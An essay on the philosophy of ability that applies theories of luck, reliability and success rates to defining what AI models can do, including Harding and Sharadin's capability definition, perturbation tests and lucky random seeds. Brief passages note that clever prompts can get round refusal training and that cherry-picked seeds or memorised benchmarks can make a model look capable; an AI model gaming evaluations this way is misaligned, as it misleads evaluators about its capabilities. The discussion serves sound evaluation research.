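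But "was able to" can mislead. The linguist Rajesh Bhatt observed in 1999 that "Ginger was able to make the shot" is often true only if she made it, which linguists call an actuality entailment. Schwarz points out that "Maisy was able to open the safe, but she didn't open the safe" sounds wrong. On this reading, "was able to" means something close to "managed to". The terrible player is then right, but we learn nothing from "I hit it, so I managed to hit it" about what he could do before he threw.

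Some languages separate the two readings in their grammar. Hindi and French have one past form for completed events (the perfective) and another for states and habits (the imperfective), and Bhatt found that the implication of success comes only with the perfective. Santorio suspects in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that such effects influence people's judgements about Boylan's examples. English speakers can express some of the same contrast by changing the verb. Austin could say "I could have holed it" after his miss, but "I was able to hole it, but I missed" would have sounded odd.

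Mandelkern therefore supports the principle with an argument about the future. Susie is five years old and hits the bull about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern finds it natural to say that there is a 0.1 percent chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. If being able required any real control over where the dart goes, the chance should be zero, because everybody knows that she has no such control.

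He considers whether people who say 0.1 percent are just estimating the chance that she will hit the bull. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she throws at all, the chance that she will hit the bull falls to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she can hit it seems to stay at 0.1 percent. Similarly, a basketball player who makes 10 percent of her free throws and has a 20 percent chance of coming off the bench has a 2 percent chance of scoring. A coach deciding whether to use her would still put the chance that she can make the shot at 10 percent.

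In symbols, if T is trying and D is doing, these judgements follow the rule

Pr(S can do A) = Pr(D | T),

where the right-hand side is the probability that S does A given that S tries. This is always at least as great as Pr(T and D), the probability that S both tries and succeeds. That is what we should expect if trying and succeeding implies being able, because no claim can be less probable than another claim that implies it. The pattern doesn't prove the implication, but the implication is a simple explanation of it.

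Mandelkern treats the card case the same way. Suppose Alice is about to draw a card. There is a 50 percent chance that she can draw a red card and a 50 percent chance that she can draw a black one. Either "Alice can draw a red card" or "Alice can draw a black card" is true, but nobody is in a position to assert either. Kenny wrongly concluded that both are false.

The argument makes it hard to maintain that "able" always requires control. But the percentages depend on mentioning an occasion. If someone asks for the chance that Kenny can spell "seize", a friend who knows he only guesses might well answer that there is none, because he can't spell it. If the question is whether he can spell it correctly this time, "fifty percent" sounds much better. Mandelkern can accept both answers, since his argument is only about specific ability. The defence therefore doesn't refute Kenny's ordinary complaint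 that he can't spell the word.

### What luck leaves out

Schwarz thinks sentences with "can" are ambiguous even when they concern a single occasion. Maisy can open the safe in what he calls the effective sense, because she can dial 448-961-5237, and dialling that number amounts to opening it. She can't open it in the transparent sense, which roughly requires being able to open it simply by deciding to, because she doesn't know what to dial. If she dials the right number by luck, that proves only the effective ability.

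He needs the stronger sense to explain what people ought to do. Even if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we wouldn't blame Maisy for failing to open it, and advising her to open it would be useless unless we told her the combination. A person's options, in this sense, include only what she would know how to bring about.

The effective sense is sometimes the natural one. Schwarz imagines a novice at darts who is slowly regaining the use of her arm after an accident. Her friends are discussing how far she can throw. If the bull is within her range, it would be true to say in that conversation that she can hit it. Schwarz also mentions the claim that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. This doesn't mean that Bolt can run that exact time at will. He ran it once, in Berlin in 2009, and people believed that he could without asking him to repeat it. The lucky darts player also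 succeeded just once, but his skill explains almost none of that success, whereas Bolt's speed explains his time.

The transparent sense is difficult to apply to machines because it depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a time traveller tells the novice that her next throw will hit the bull. Schwarz accepts that she can then hit it even in the transparent sense, although she is no better at darts, because the hit is no longer an accident from her point of view. For a language model, we would have to find out what it knows about its own output, which is harder than finding out whether its code works.

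Santorio tries to exclude luck without mentioning knowledge or agency. He notes that steel is "able to withstand" great pressure, though it makes no decisions. On his account, "S is able to do A" takes for granted that if S does A, some state of S is enough to bring it about, given suitable background circumstances. An expert darts player's intention to throw produces the right movement, and the dart hits the target unless something like a gust of wind interferes. A beginner can have the same intention, but the result also depends on chance.

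When a sentence takes something false for granted, affirming it and denying it often both seem wrong. Santorio thinks this is why the owner of a lottery ticket is neither "able to win" nor "unable to win". It would also explain why a lucky hit doesn't show that a beginner is able to hit the bull, while "she is unable to hit it, but she will" sounds contradictory. He finds that "can" is acceptable in some cases where "is able to" sounds wrong. For example, a speaker may say that a first-time player can hit the bull on this throw because beginners are sometimes lucky.

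Mandelkern objects that a question sounds defective when it takes something false for granted, such as asking how likely Liam is to miss another rent payment when he has never missed one. But it sounds fine to ask how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bull.

Another difficulty is that Santorio's condition requires a state that is enough to produce success, and even good players miss. A golfer who holes 98 percent of his short putts satisfies it only if we count the absence of a twitch among the background circumstances. But if the background can include whatever the stroke needs to succeed, the beginner also satisfies the condition whenever a throw goes in. To distinguish the two players, we would have to say how much good fortune a player can rely on before a success counts as luck.

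Boylan argues that past success implies past ability, even if nobody could have ascribed the ability in advance. His argument uses the idea that the future is open. If tomorrow's sea battle depends on a coin that a ruler will toss this evening, a prediction of the battle isn't yet true or false, but once the battle takes place, people can say that the prediction was right. Likewise, there is no region of the board that the poor player can definitely hit before he throws, but afterward there is one that he was able to hit.

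This fits well with how people talk about darts. It also gives the lucky player an ability that is of no use to him. His team-mates couldn't have relied on it before the throw, and they can't use it to predict the next one.

### "The model can do this, because it just did"

In a blog post, *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz describes a machine that fires a dart every minute in a random direction. He asks whether it has the ability to hit the bull on its next throw if that throw will in fact miss. He is somewhat tempted to say yes, perhaps because choosing a direction at random looks a little like making a decision. He isn't sure about a version in which the direction is fixed and the randomness comes from wind between the machine and the board.

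A language model could be compared to either machine. If "the model" includes the program that draws its tokens, the randomness is inside it, as in the first version. If "the model" means only the weights, the randomness comes from outside, like the wind. In both cases, a correct answer shows that the system can produce one in the effective sense, because it has just done so.

When the engineer's second run passes her tests and she says, "The model can do this, because it just did," she may be right. The inference holds if "this" means producing a correct repair on that run. It also holds if she means that the weights, prompt and settings allow a correct repair, and the successful run refutes a colleague who claimed that no run could succeed.

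Her statement doesn't imply that her colleague will get a working repair if he sends the same prompt tomorrow, though he may take it that way. She could have said the same of the model with one good seed in a hundred million, or even of a program that printed tokens at random and happened to print the repair. Her statement also doesn't imply that the model can repair other faults of the same kind, which would require something like Nowell-Smith's condition.

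The difference matters most when a guess has a good chance of being right. A model that answers yes or no at random when asked whether a number is prime will often be right, as Kenny was about "seize", even though it can't tell primes from other numbers. A long repair that passes thorough tests is more like Bolt's race, because very few guesses would produce it. How much a single success should count as evidence of ability depends partly on how likely a guess was to produce it.

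The past tense is ambiguous too. "The model was able to repair the fault" is true, in the sense Bhatt described, if the model repaired it once, but a reader may take it to describe what the model can generally do. The sentence is also true whether the engineer ran the model once or a thousand times to get that one repair. The reader can tell these cases apart if the engineer reports both the number of runs and the number of successes.

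## How often must someone succeed to count as able?

A golfer who holes 49 of 50 short putts can hole short putts, but a darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime can't hit the bull. An obvious explanation is that ability depends on how often a person succeeds. But it is hard to say how often is enough, and which attempts count.

### Jaster's success view

Jaster has worked out this proposal in detail. On what Jaster calls the success view,

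An agent has the ability to perform an action if and only if it performs that action in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to.

A situation is a stretch of time within a possible world, since one world may contain many attempts. Let I be the size of the set of relevant situations in which S intends to do A, and P the size of the part of that set in which S does A. S's modal success rate is P / I, where "modal" means that it covers what could happen as well as what does. An agent's track record covers only actual attempts. Someone who has never struck a match because she never had a reason to has no track record at it, but she may still have a high modal success rate. A track record is evidence of the modal rate, but luck can make the record better or worse than that rate.

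Under the conditional analysis, the golfer's ability depends on the one putt he missed, whereas the success view treats that putt as one situation among many. If we hold his skill fixed and let the breeze and the twitches vary, he holes the putt in nearly all the relevant situations. The hopeless darts player fails in most of his, and his one bullseye hardly changes the proportion. The success view also handles Kenny's card example. Someone who intends to draw a card that is red or black succeeds practically every time, while someone who intends to draw a red one succeeds about half the time, which Jaster attributes to mere luck.

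The account also correctly implies that the man who is too afraid of spiders to try to touch one lacks the ability to do so. If we hold his phobia fixed, he intends to touch a spider in no relevant situation, so I is zero and the ratio P / I is undefined. He therefore does not have a sufficiently high success rate.

Jaster writes "intends" rather than "tries" because trying is arguably itself an action. If being able to act meant succeeding often enough when one tries, then being able to try would mean trying often enough when one tries to try, and so on without end.

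Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, argues that this kind of definition overlooks some failures. He imagines Emma, who can take a red sugar ball only by trying to. She takes the ball whenever she tries, but there is a small risk that a lapse in her thinking, such as a moment of distraction, will stop her from trying. Her ability is slightly fallible, yet she succeeds in 100 percent of the situations in which she tries. Replacing "tries" with "intends" doesn't help, because a lapse can also stop her from forming the intention. Counting every situation in which she doesn't try as a failure doesn't work either, because a person who doesn't want a sugar ball would then count as less able to take one. Storrs-Fox concludes that degrees of ability aren't proportions of this kind. The objection makes little practical difference for putts and darts, because the player nearly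 always gets as far as trying, but it matters more for tasks that people often fail to start.

### Degrees and standards

Since a success rate is a number, the success view allows for degrees of ability. A weather forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better than a colleague who is wrong every other time. But people also compare the quality of what someone does, as when they prefer the pianist who plays a piece with more feeling. Jaster combines the two in a toy model:

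SR = (m × R) + (n × A).

Here R is the proportion of successes, and A is the average quality of the performances, from 0 for not doing the thing at all to 1 for doing it ideally. The weights m and n reflect what matters in the context. For an archer, n is usually zero, because one hit counts as much as another. Suppose one forecaster has R = 0.9 and A = 0.4, because she is usually right but vague, and another has R = 0.6 and A = 0.5. With equal weights of 0.5, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.55. If precision matters much more, so that m = 0.1 and n = 0.9, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.51. The average isn't always the right measure of quality, since we may judge a pianist by her best performance and an emergency doctor by his worst.

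The context also determines how high the overall success rate has to be. Jaster describes someone who has driven a car only once or twice. If a friend asks whether she can drive, she may correctly say yes when the car has to be moved across an empty car park, and no when it has to be driven across a crowded city. Her skill is the same in both cases, just as a boy's height is the same whether we call him tall for his kindergarten or not tall enough to reach the window sill.

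Which situations are relevant also depends on context, which affects what the success view implies about Austin. Suppose we hold fixed every fact about the missed putt, including the twitch. If determinism is true, the only situation left is the one in which he misses, so his success rate is zero. Jaster, following Honoré, calls an ability in this sense a "particular ability", and by that standard Austin couldn't have holed the putt. If we let the twitch vary, he could have. The success view can therefore accommodate both Honoré and most golfers by interpreting them as holding different facts fixed. It fits Austin's own view less well, because he claimed that he could have holed the putt even with the conditions held fixed.

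### People who can do something but usually fail

Ernest Sosa and John Greco, who explain knowledge as true belief that a person reaches through ability, both require something like success in well over half of the relevant situations. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that would, in suitably normal conditions, "ensure (or make highly likely)" success. For Greco, an ability requires a high rate of success across close possible worlds, given the right conditions and environment, so it doesn't count against the baseball player Derek Jeter that he can't hit a ball in the dark or in a war zone. Sosa and Greco require a high success rate to exclude luck, since someone who guesses the right answer doesn't know it.

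"Unreliability does not equal inability," Turri writes in *Unreliable Knowledge*. Ted Williams, whom Turri considers the best hitter ever in baseball, got a hit only about four times in ten in his best season. Alexander Ovechkin scored more goals than any other player in the National Hockey League between 2005 and 2010, but he took 2,159 shots to score 269, about eight per goal. Neither man was reliable in the sense Turri takes from the epistemologist William Alston, which requires success considerably more than half the time. Yet many of their hits and goals were achievements that came from ability. Turri also describes Geno, an eleven-month-old who lets go of the couch and takes his first two steps towards his father. Geno couldn't dependably do it again, but he was beginning to be able to walk.

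A defender of Sosa and Greco might say that Williams did have a reliable ability to get a hit four times in ten. Turri answers that this abandons the original requirement that an ability mostly succeed. By the same reasoning, Kenny would also have a reliable ability to spell "seize" correctly half the time.

Turri is mainly concerned with the theory of knowledge. He argues that knowledge is an achievement and that achievements don't require reliable abilities, so we should expect knowledge not to require them either. Dixon (2020) replies that some achievements do require reliability, such as winning a darts tournament, where a player often has to hit the mark repeatedly. Turri can then claim only that some achievements don't require it, and knowledge might be one that does. Turri answers a similar objection by saying that he is describing what is typical of achievements, as when we say that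 cats don't have two faces, although a few do. *Abilism Ascendant?* (2022) also concludes that he hasn't made his case. That may be right about knowledge, but Williams is still a counterexample to any general rule that an able person mostly succeeds.

The success view can allow for the batter by setting a low threshold for batting. Vetter and Jaster say that the reliability an ability requires varies widely and that some abilities require none, since an innovative artist may produce great work only once or twice in a lifetime. They also cite Kenny's view that a single performance may be enough to show that a man can push his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. This is consistent with Kenny's denial that the darts player who hit the bull had the ability to do so, because luck can explain a hopeless player's bull but not a tightrope crossing with a wheelbarrow.

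Luck is a problem for any view on which only the proportion of successes matters. Williams succeeded about 40 percent of the time at best, and someone who wants to draw a red card succeeds 50 percent of the time. Any single threshold that counts Williams as able also counts the card player as able. The success view therefore needs a higher threshold for cards than for batting. Appealing to context allows the thresholds to differ but doesn't explain why they should. A plausible explanation is that anybody draws a red card half the time, while an untrained person facing a professional pitcher would almost never get a hit. "Sufficiently high" should therefore mean, among other things, well above the rate that someone without the ability would achieve.

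### An ability good enough to promise

Mele's article *Agents' Abilities* (2003) distinguishes three levels of ability, from lowest to highest: a simple ability to do A, an ability to do A intentionally, and a more reliable ability that Mele associates with promising to do A. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, gives the example of a novice who, blindfolded and standing on one leg, solves a Rubik's cube by chance. That one success is enough for a simple ability. A basketball player who makes half her free throws also has the ability to make them intentionally, because when the ball goes in, she has done what she meant to do by using her skill. But she lacks the highest level of ability, because it would be rash to promise that the next one will go in, as opposed to promising to turn up for the game.

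A promise invites someone else to rely on the person who makes it. This gives the threshold a purpose but doesn't set it at a fixed number. Succeeding nine times in ten may be good enough for a promise to bring milk, but it isn't for a promise to catch a child who is about to jump off a high wall.

Mele's levels also make the dispute over Williams less puzzling. Williams could get a hit intentionally, but he couldn't properly have promised one each time he came to bat. Turri is right that Williams had an ability, but it wasn't reliable enough to justify betting everything on his next attempt.

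### Repeating a success and succeeding elsewhere

"Reliable" can mean that a person succeeds again and again in the same conditions, or that she succeeds across many different conditions. Suppose Ann parks perfectly every time in the space outside her house but can't park anywhere else. Ben succeeds six times in ten on any street, in any car and in any weather. Ann is reliable only in the first sense, and Ben only in the second.

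If p(c) is the success rate in conditions c, then Ann's p(c) is 1 outside her house and 0 elsewhere, and Ben's is 0.6 everywhere. Averaged over ten streets, one of them Ann's, she scores 10 percent and he scores 60. Ben looks far more able on average, but Ann is the better choice for parking a car outside her house. The averages also don't show whether trying again would help. It is worth letting Ben retry after a failure, but Ann will fail on a strange street however often she tries.

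Jaster treats both as contributions to one success rate. Kikkert argues that ability involves two kinds of robustness, local control and global availability. An agent has local control over an action if she can do it in a way that would also succeed in all the nearest situations, where things are only slightly different. An action is globally available to her if it is an option for her in a wide variety of circumstances. A learner driver may have local control when she parks in one particular space, although parking isn't an option for her in most others. Rolling a number lower than six with a fair die is an option almost anywhere and works five times in six, a far better rate than Williams ever managed, but the person rolling has no control over the result.

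Kikkert requires success in all the nearest situations, not just most of them, because small risks add up. A translator who gets each sentence right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, will get all of a hundred sentences right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If a high proportion of successes were enough for exercising an ability, she could exercise her ability on every sentence and still be lucky to get the whole text right. But Kikkert thinks that someone who exercises the ability to translate every sentence must also be exercising the ability to translate the text.

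The requirement seems too strict for people who fail for small reasons. Kikkert's account can handle the golfer's twitch, because it counts a situation as near only if it is at least as normal for the task as the actual one, and a twitch may be abnormal. But it is normal for Williams to fail to get a hit. If a slightly different swing would have sent the ball to a fielder, Kikkert's standard implies that Williams's hit wasn't an exercise of ability, which is hard to believe. We could instead accept that the translator was partly lucky, since translating a hundred sentences without a mistake is harder than translating any one of them. It is then more natural to treat local control as a matter of degree. Kikkert already allows that an agent has more of it the further away the nearest failure is.

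### Counting possible situations

There are usually infinitely many relevant situations, which makes it unclear what a proportion of them is. In Jaster's example, the length of each of a jumper's hairs could vary continuously without affecting her muscles, so there are infinitely many situations in which she intends to jump and infinitely many in which she succeeds. We can't get a meaningful proportion by dividing one infinity by the other.

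The same difficulty arises with a dartboard, where comparing areas solves it. The bull and the board both contain infinitely many points, but the bull takes up less than one percent of the scoring area. Area is an example of what mathematicians call a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to sets. Jaster follows John Bigelow's 1976 suggestion to use the similarity between worlds as a kind of distance and then compare the sizes of regions. If that fails, Jaster would use probabilities instead.

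It is harder to choose among the many possible measures. Suppose a golfer holes 98 percent of his short putts when the wind is below 10 miles an hour and 50 percent when it is between 10 and 40. If every wind speed up to 40 counts equally, his success rate is 62 percent. If we weight the speeds by how often he meets them, and the wind is below 10 on nine days in ten, it is 93 percent. The first figure might interest someone organising a tournament on a windy coast, and the second would suit his regular partner. Jaster admits that finding the right measure for a given purpose is "far from trivial". Here the choice changes his success rate by 31 points, which could easily matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

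Part of the problem disappears for a language model, because the number of seeds is finite and the share on which it succeeds is therefore well defined. But this share covers only repetitions of the same prompt. There is no comparable list of all the ways people might word the request, and no obvious reason to count each wording equally.

### Why people waver over "I can hit the bullseye"

A darts player who hits the bullseye 40 percent of the time may hesitate to say either "I can hit the bullseye" or "I can't". If she is talking about her general ability, the success view has a simple explanation for her hesitation. "Sufficiently high" is vague, like "tall", and she is a borderline case. No single extra hit in a thousand throws would take her from unable to able.

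It is less clear that vagueness explains why people hesitate over a single throw. Mandelkern observes that most people have mixed feelings when an "iffy" player says "I can hit a bullseye on this throw", and feel much the same about "If I try to hit a bullseye on this throw, I'll succeed". He suggests keeping Stalnaker's single closest world but allowing that it may be indeterminate which world that is, and so whether the dart hits the bullseye in it.

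People hesitate over general claims about ability because the threshold for success is vague, but that doesn't explain their hesitation over a single throw by Susie, the child who is very bad at darts. She is far below any reasonable threshold, yet Santorio finds that "Susie can't hit the bullseye on this throw" doesn't sound plainly true. Her boast that she can hit it on this throw sounds wrong, but so does her mother's reply that she can't because she isn't good enough, since Susie might get lucky. "Susie can't hit the bullseye" has no such problem as a claim about her darts in general. The success view can explain the difference if "on this throw" invites us to hold all the facts fixed. There is then only one relevant situation, so the success rate is either 0 or 1, and people hesitate because the outcome is unknown or not yet settled.

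No fixed threshold for ability would work. A pilot who lands safely nine times in ten can't land a plane by any standard a passenger would accept, while Williams could hit with less than half that success rate. Any threshold low enough to include Williams would also include the pilot. The threshold can also change for one person, which is why the learner driver can say yes in the car park and no in the city without changing her mind about her driving. The success view therefore needs a threshold that varies with context to describe how people use "can", not just to avoid counterexamples.

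On the success view, once the task, the situations and the standard are fixed, nobody can count as unable while someone with a lower success rate counts as able. But the view doesn't tell us which standard to use. Two people could agree on how often a learner parks successfully, and on which streets, and still disagree about whether she can park. They would then have to discuss what they need her to do and how bad a failure would be. Anyone who sets a numerical threshold for an AI system would have to discuss the same things.

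## Does "would reliably succeed if it tried" define what an AI model can do?

Austin's missed putt and Kenny's lucky dart are both problems for the conditional analysis. One repair is to say that being able to do something means that one would *reliably* succeed if one tried. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose such a definition for AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. They complain that people who evaluate and regulate models constantly talk about what models can do without explaining what such claims mean.

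They are concerned with general capabilities, such as being able to add, rather than with whether a model can add on its next run. They assume that today's models aren't agents, but the definition doesn't depend on this assumption.

### One question and one verdict

To test for a capability, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as exercising it. For adding two-digit numbers, she might use pairs such as 23 and 34, and count an answer as right if it equals the sum. Harding and Sharadin call each pair a query. She can turn the same query into different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The wording is one of the background conditions, along with the tools, the sampling method and everything else around the model.

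The simplest protocol runs the model once, on one query under one set of background conditions, and credits it with the capability only if the answer is right. Harding and Sharadin reject this protocol. It can miss a capability the model has or credit the model with one it lacks. A model that adds correctly 98 times in 100 has a 2% chance of failing the test, and a model that picks a whole number from 50 to 60 at random has a one in eleven chance of passing when the correct answer is in that range.

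Their extreme example of a lucky pass is an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and draws every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a real language model could produce. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the correct answer to an addition problem takes one token for "57" and another to end the text, it will answer correctly about once in 2.5 billion attempts. Under the simple protocol, an evaluator who saw that attempt would have to conclude that UNIFORM can add.

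Harding and Sharadin therefore require reliability. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. Reliability has to be tested on a range of queries, so a few hand-picked examples of a model's best work are weak evidence. With a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

### Failing because the conditions are bad

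Asking many questions under one set of conditions reduces the effect of luck, but a capable model may still fail most of them if the conditions don't suit it. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get them wrong when he is distracted or the light is poor. He still has the skill in those conditions. Cognitive scientists call the skill his competence and what he does on a given occasion his performance. The prompt can affect a language model's performance much as the lighting affects Kevin's. Showing the model a few worked examples, or asking it to write out its steps, often improves its answers without changing its weights.

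This suggests that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds across queries under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers have something like this in mind.

A good reason to say "some" conditions rather than "normal" ones is that two people with the same ability may need different conditions to show it. Kittle describes Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about comparing models. Giving two models the same prompt may handicap one of them, so they would let the evaluator look for the prompt that works best for each.

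### Getting the right answer by coincidence

A model can also give right answers for reasons unrelated to the capability. Suppose the evaluator tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has only followed her instruction. Or suppose she tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the number happens to be 57. Harding and Sharadin say that neither answer is evidence that the model can add. Their third requirement, non-coincidence, is that a definition should explain why such successes don't count and give evaluators a way to identify them.

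A second sum would probably reveal both tricks, but coincidental success can also happen often. Suppose Kevin has already seen every vase in the test and remembers its label. He gets them all right, but he may be unable to judge a vase he hasn't seen. Or the forgeries might happen to be the vases in the worst condition, so he does equally well by looking for chips and cracks.

Both happen with real models. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, which makes a high score on them poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also cite work on an older language model, BERT, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. A model using that shortcut would conclude from "the dog chased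 the cat" that "the cat chased the dog". BERT did worse once researchers wrote questions on which its shortcuts gave wrong answers.

A model can therefore lack a capability even if its success rate on a test meets whatever threshold we set. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem in models that developers had trained by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. These models did significantly worse on a newer set of competition problems, which suggests that some of the training had fitted them to the older test rather than to mathematics in general, though the newer problems may also have been harder.

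Success through memorisation isn't always a coincidence, though. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would accept that he can detect forgeries, since his method would never fail. An auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has seen could also sensibly employ him.

### The definition and the perturbation test

In plain words, Harding and Sharadin propose that

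a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across queries, whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

The clause about explanation replaces "tries" in the older analysis. Kittle objects that definitions based on trying can't cover things without minds, such as an asteroid able to cause a mass extinction. Harding and Sharadin largely avoid this objection because they can explain an output by its goal without claiming that the model has a will. The test of such an explanation is whether it correctly predicts what the model would have done with a different input.

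They turn this into a test with two conditions. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes it in a way that doesn't.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers "57". If the model is adding, its answer should change to 58 when she changes 23 to 24, and it should stay 57 when she keeps the original numbers but writes "plus" for "+". A model instructed to output 57 fails the first test because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34. A model instructed to output a random number will probably fail the second because its number is likely to change. She can also test directly whether a model is copying the number in its instruction by replacing the 57 there with 62. If the model then outputs 62, it was copying and not adding.

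Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the text changes the correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. It is also unclear how much an evaluator has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. And if two capabilities would always produce the same outputs, an evaluator cannot tell them apart by testing outputs. They therefore offer the test as one way to apply the definition, and expect that researchers will sometimes have to examine the computations inside the model.

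### The protocol applied to addition

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers would proceed as follows:

1. She chooses many queries, say 200 pairs of numbers.
2. She chooses several sets of background conditions. One might be a bare question, and another a prompt that asks the model to write out its steps.
3. She runs every query under each set of conditions.
4. She applies the perturbation test to each output and discards those that aren't directed at adding.
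5. If the model reliably gets the remaining sums right under at least one set of conditions, she concludes that it can add. If it does so under none, she concludes that it can't.

Suppose that with the bare question, 180 outputs remain after the fourth step and 120 of them (67 percent) are right. With the longer prompt, 190 remain and 186 (98 percent) are right. If 98 percent is reliable enough for her purpose, the model can add, and its poor results with the bare question don't count against it.

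The number of discarded outputs also matters. If only five outputs had remained, five correct answers would be weak evidence that the model can add, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. A negative verdict is also less secure than a positive one, because one set of conditions that works is enough to show that the model can add, but the evaluator can't try every prompt to show that it can't.

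### The putt and the bullseye again

The definition gives sensible results in both kinds of case. The model that got 186 sums right also got four wrong, although it was adding each time. On those four sums it was false that it would succeed if it tried, so on the older analysis it would lack the capability. This definition requires only that the model would reliably succeed if it tried, so it still counts as capable. That doesn't show that it could have got those four sums right on the runs where it failed. Austin made that kind of claim about his putt, but Harding and Sharadin aren't trying to define that sense of "could".

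UNIFORM's one correct sum doesn't meet the definition, because UNIFORM isn't reliable and isn't trying to add: its output has nothing to do with the numbers in the prompt. Kenny's darts player is trying, since he is aiming at the bull, so only the word "reliably" excludes him.

The perturbation test can treat an occasional failure as a case of not trying. Suppose a model that adds correctly 98 percent of the time answers "67" to 23 + 34. To check whether it was adding, the evaluator rewords the question, and this time it answers 57, as it nearly always does. The output changed although the sum didn't, so under a strict application of the test, the 67 wasn't directed at adding and she discards it. That keeps the error off the model's record by treating the model as if it hadn't tried, whereas Austin insisted that he did try. By contrast, a model that always fails to carry, and so answers 51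 to 23 + 38 however she words the question, would count as trying and failing.

Harding and Sharadin clearly want to allow for a model trying and failing. The evaluator can do so by running each version of the question several times and comparing the most common answers. If the most common answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, she can treat the occasional 67 as a failed attempt to add.

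The definition works less well for a model that never tries. Developers often train models on human judgements of their answers, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly affects how often a model attempts a harmful task, not how well it does the task, since a clever prompt can often get round the refusal. But if no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, we would want to say that it had lost the capability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arose with the man who can't bring himself to try to touch a spider.

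As a remedy, they suggest requiring that the model have a suitable action available, where availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. Kittle complains that "available", as other philosophers use it in this way, has no clear meaning for things without minds. Probability has a clear meaning, but someone would still have to decide how probable an output must be for the action to count as available.

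### A lucky seed

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and they count the sampling procedure, including the random seed, among the background conditions. This is a reasonable way to separate a model from its surroundings, but the definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under *some* background conditions. They don't discuss what follows if those conditions can include a lucky seed, so the argument below and the amendment it leads to are not theirs.

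Suppose a model attempts seven problems and has a 5 percent success rate on each. An evaluator sets one seed at the start and runs the problems in order, so each uses the next part of the same random series. vLLM, a program that runs language models, works roughly like this. According to its documentation page *Reproducibility*, a single seed sets the random number generators for a whole run, which keeps results consistent between runs even at temperatures above zero.

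If the seven results are independent, the chance that a given seed leads to seven successes is 0.05^7, or about 1 in 1.3 billion. We should expect about three such seeds among the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds. With any one of them fixed, the model solves all seven problems every time. Its outputs are directed at the problems and it succeeds across the queries, so by the definition it can solve such problems, even though it fails 19 times in 20 when the seed varies. If eight successes out of ten are reliable enough, we should expect about seven seeds with which the same model would pass a set of ten problems.

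The evaluator would have to try more than a billion seeds on average to find a shared one. If she could choose a separate seed for each problem, she would need only about 20 attempts per problem, or 140 in all, to compile a list of seeds that makes the model look perfect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the option of separate seeds for another program.

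A defender could reply that "across queries" means across all the relevant queries. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to add, and almost certainly no 32-bit seed would make a model with a 5 percent success rate answer most of them correctly. This reply is good for broad capabilities but doesn't help with narrow ones, such as repairing one particular fault, where there may be a single query and one seed in twenty produces the right answer. The 32-bit limit is also just a feature of some software. If any series of random draws can count as a background condition, then for any finite set of queries some series gives a right answer to every one, provided that each right answer has some chance of occurring.

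The perturbation test might catch some lucky seeds, because rewording a problem changes the token probabilities, so the same draws may lead to a wrong answer. But an evaluator who discarded the lucky answer for that reason would also have to discard every random slip. If she compares usual answers instead, the model can count as genuinely attempting the problems. Like Kenny's darts player, it is trying but is bad at the task.

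### Putting the seed under "reliably"

A better solution is to leave the seed out of the conditions that the evaluator may choose, and to require success across seeds as well as queries. Let B be all the background conditions except the seed, s the seed, and t the success rate that counts as reliable. The two versions are then:

- Seed among the conditions: for some B and some s, Pr(success | attempt, B, s) ≥ t.
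- Seed under "reliably": for some B, Pr(success | attempt, B) ≥ t.

The query varies in both versions, but the seed varies only in the second. The model with a 5 percent success rate passes the first version if it has a lucky seed. It fails the second unless some other prompt or setting makes it better at the problems. A model with a 98 percent success rate passes both.

An evaluator can reasonably choose the prompt but not the seed, because a good prompt usually helps with new problems of the same kind and a lucky seed doesn't. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a small model with 16 fixed seeds on 30 competition problems from 2024. Its scores ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 percent across the seeds. On the 2025 problems, the seed that had scored highest got only 20.0 percent, below the 16-seed average of 23.7, and the seed that had scored lowest got 26.7. A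 prompt that helped with one year's problems but not the next year's would be just as suspect. The evaluator can check for this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and testing it on another.

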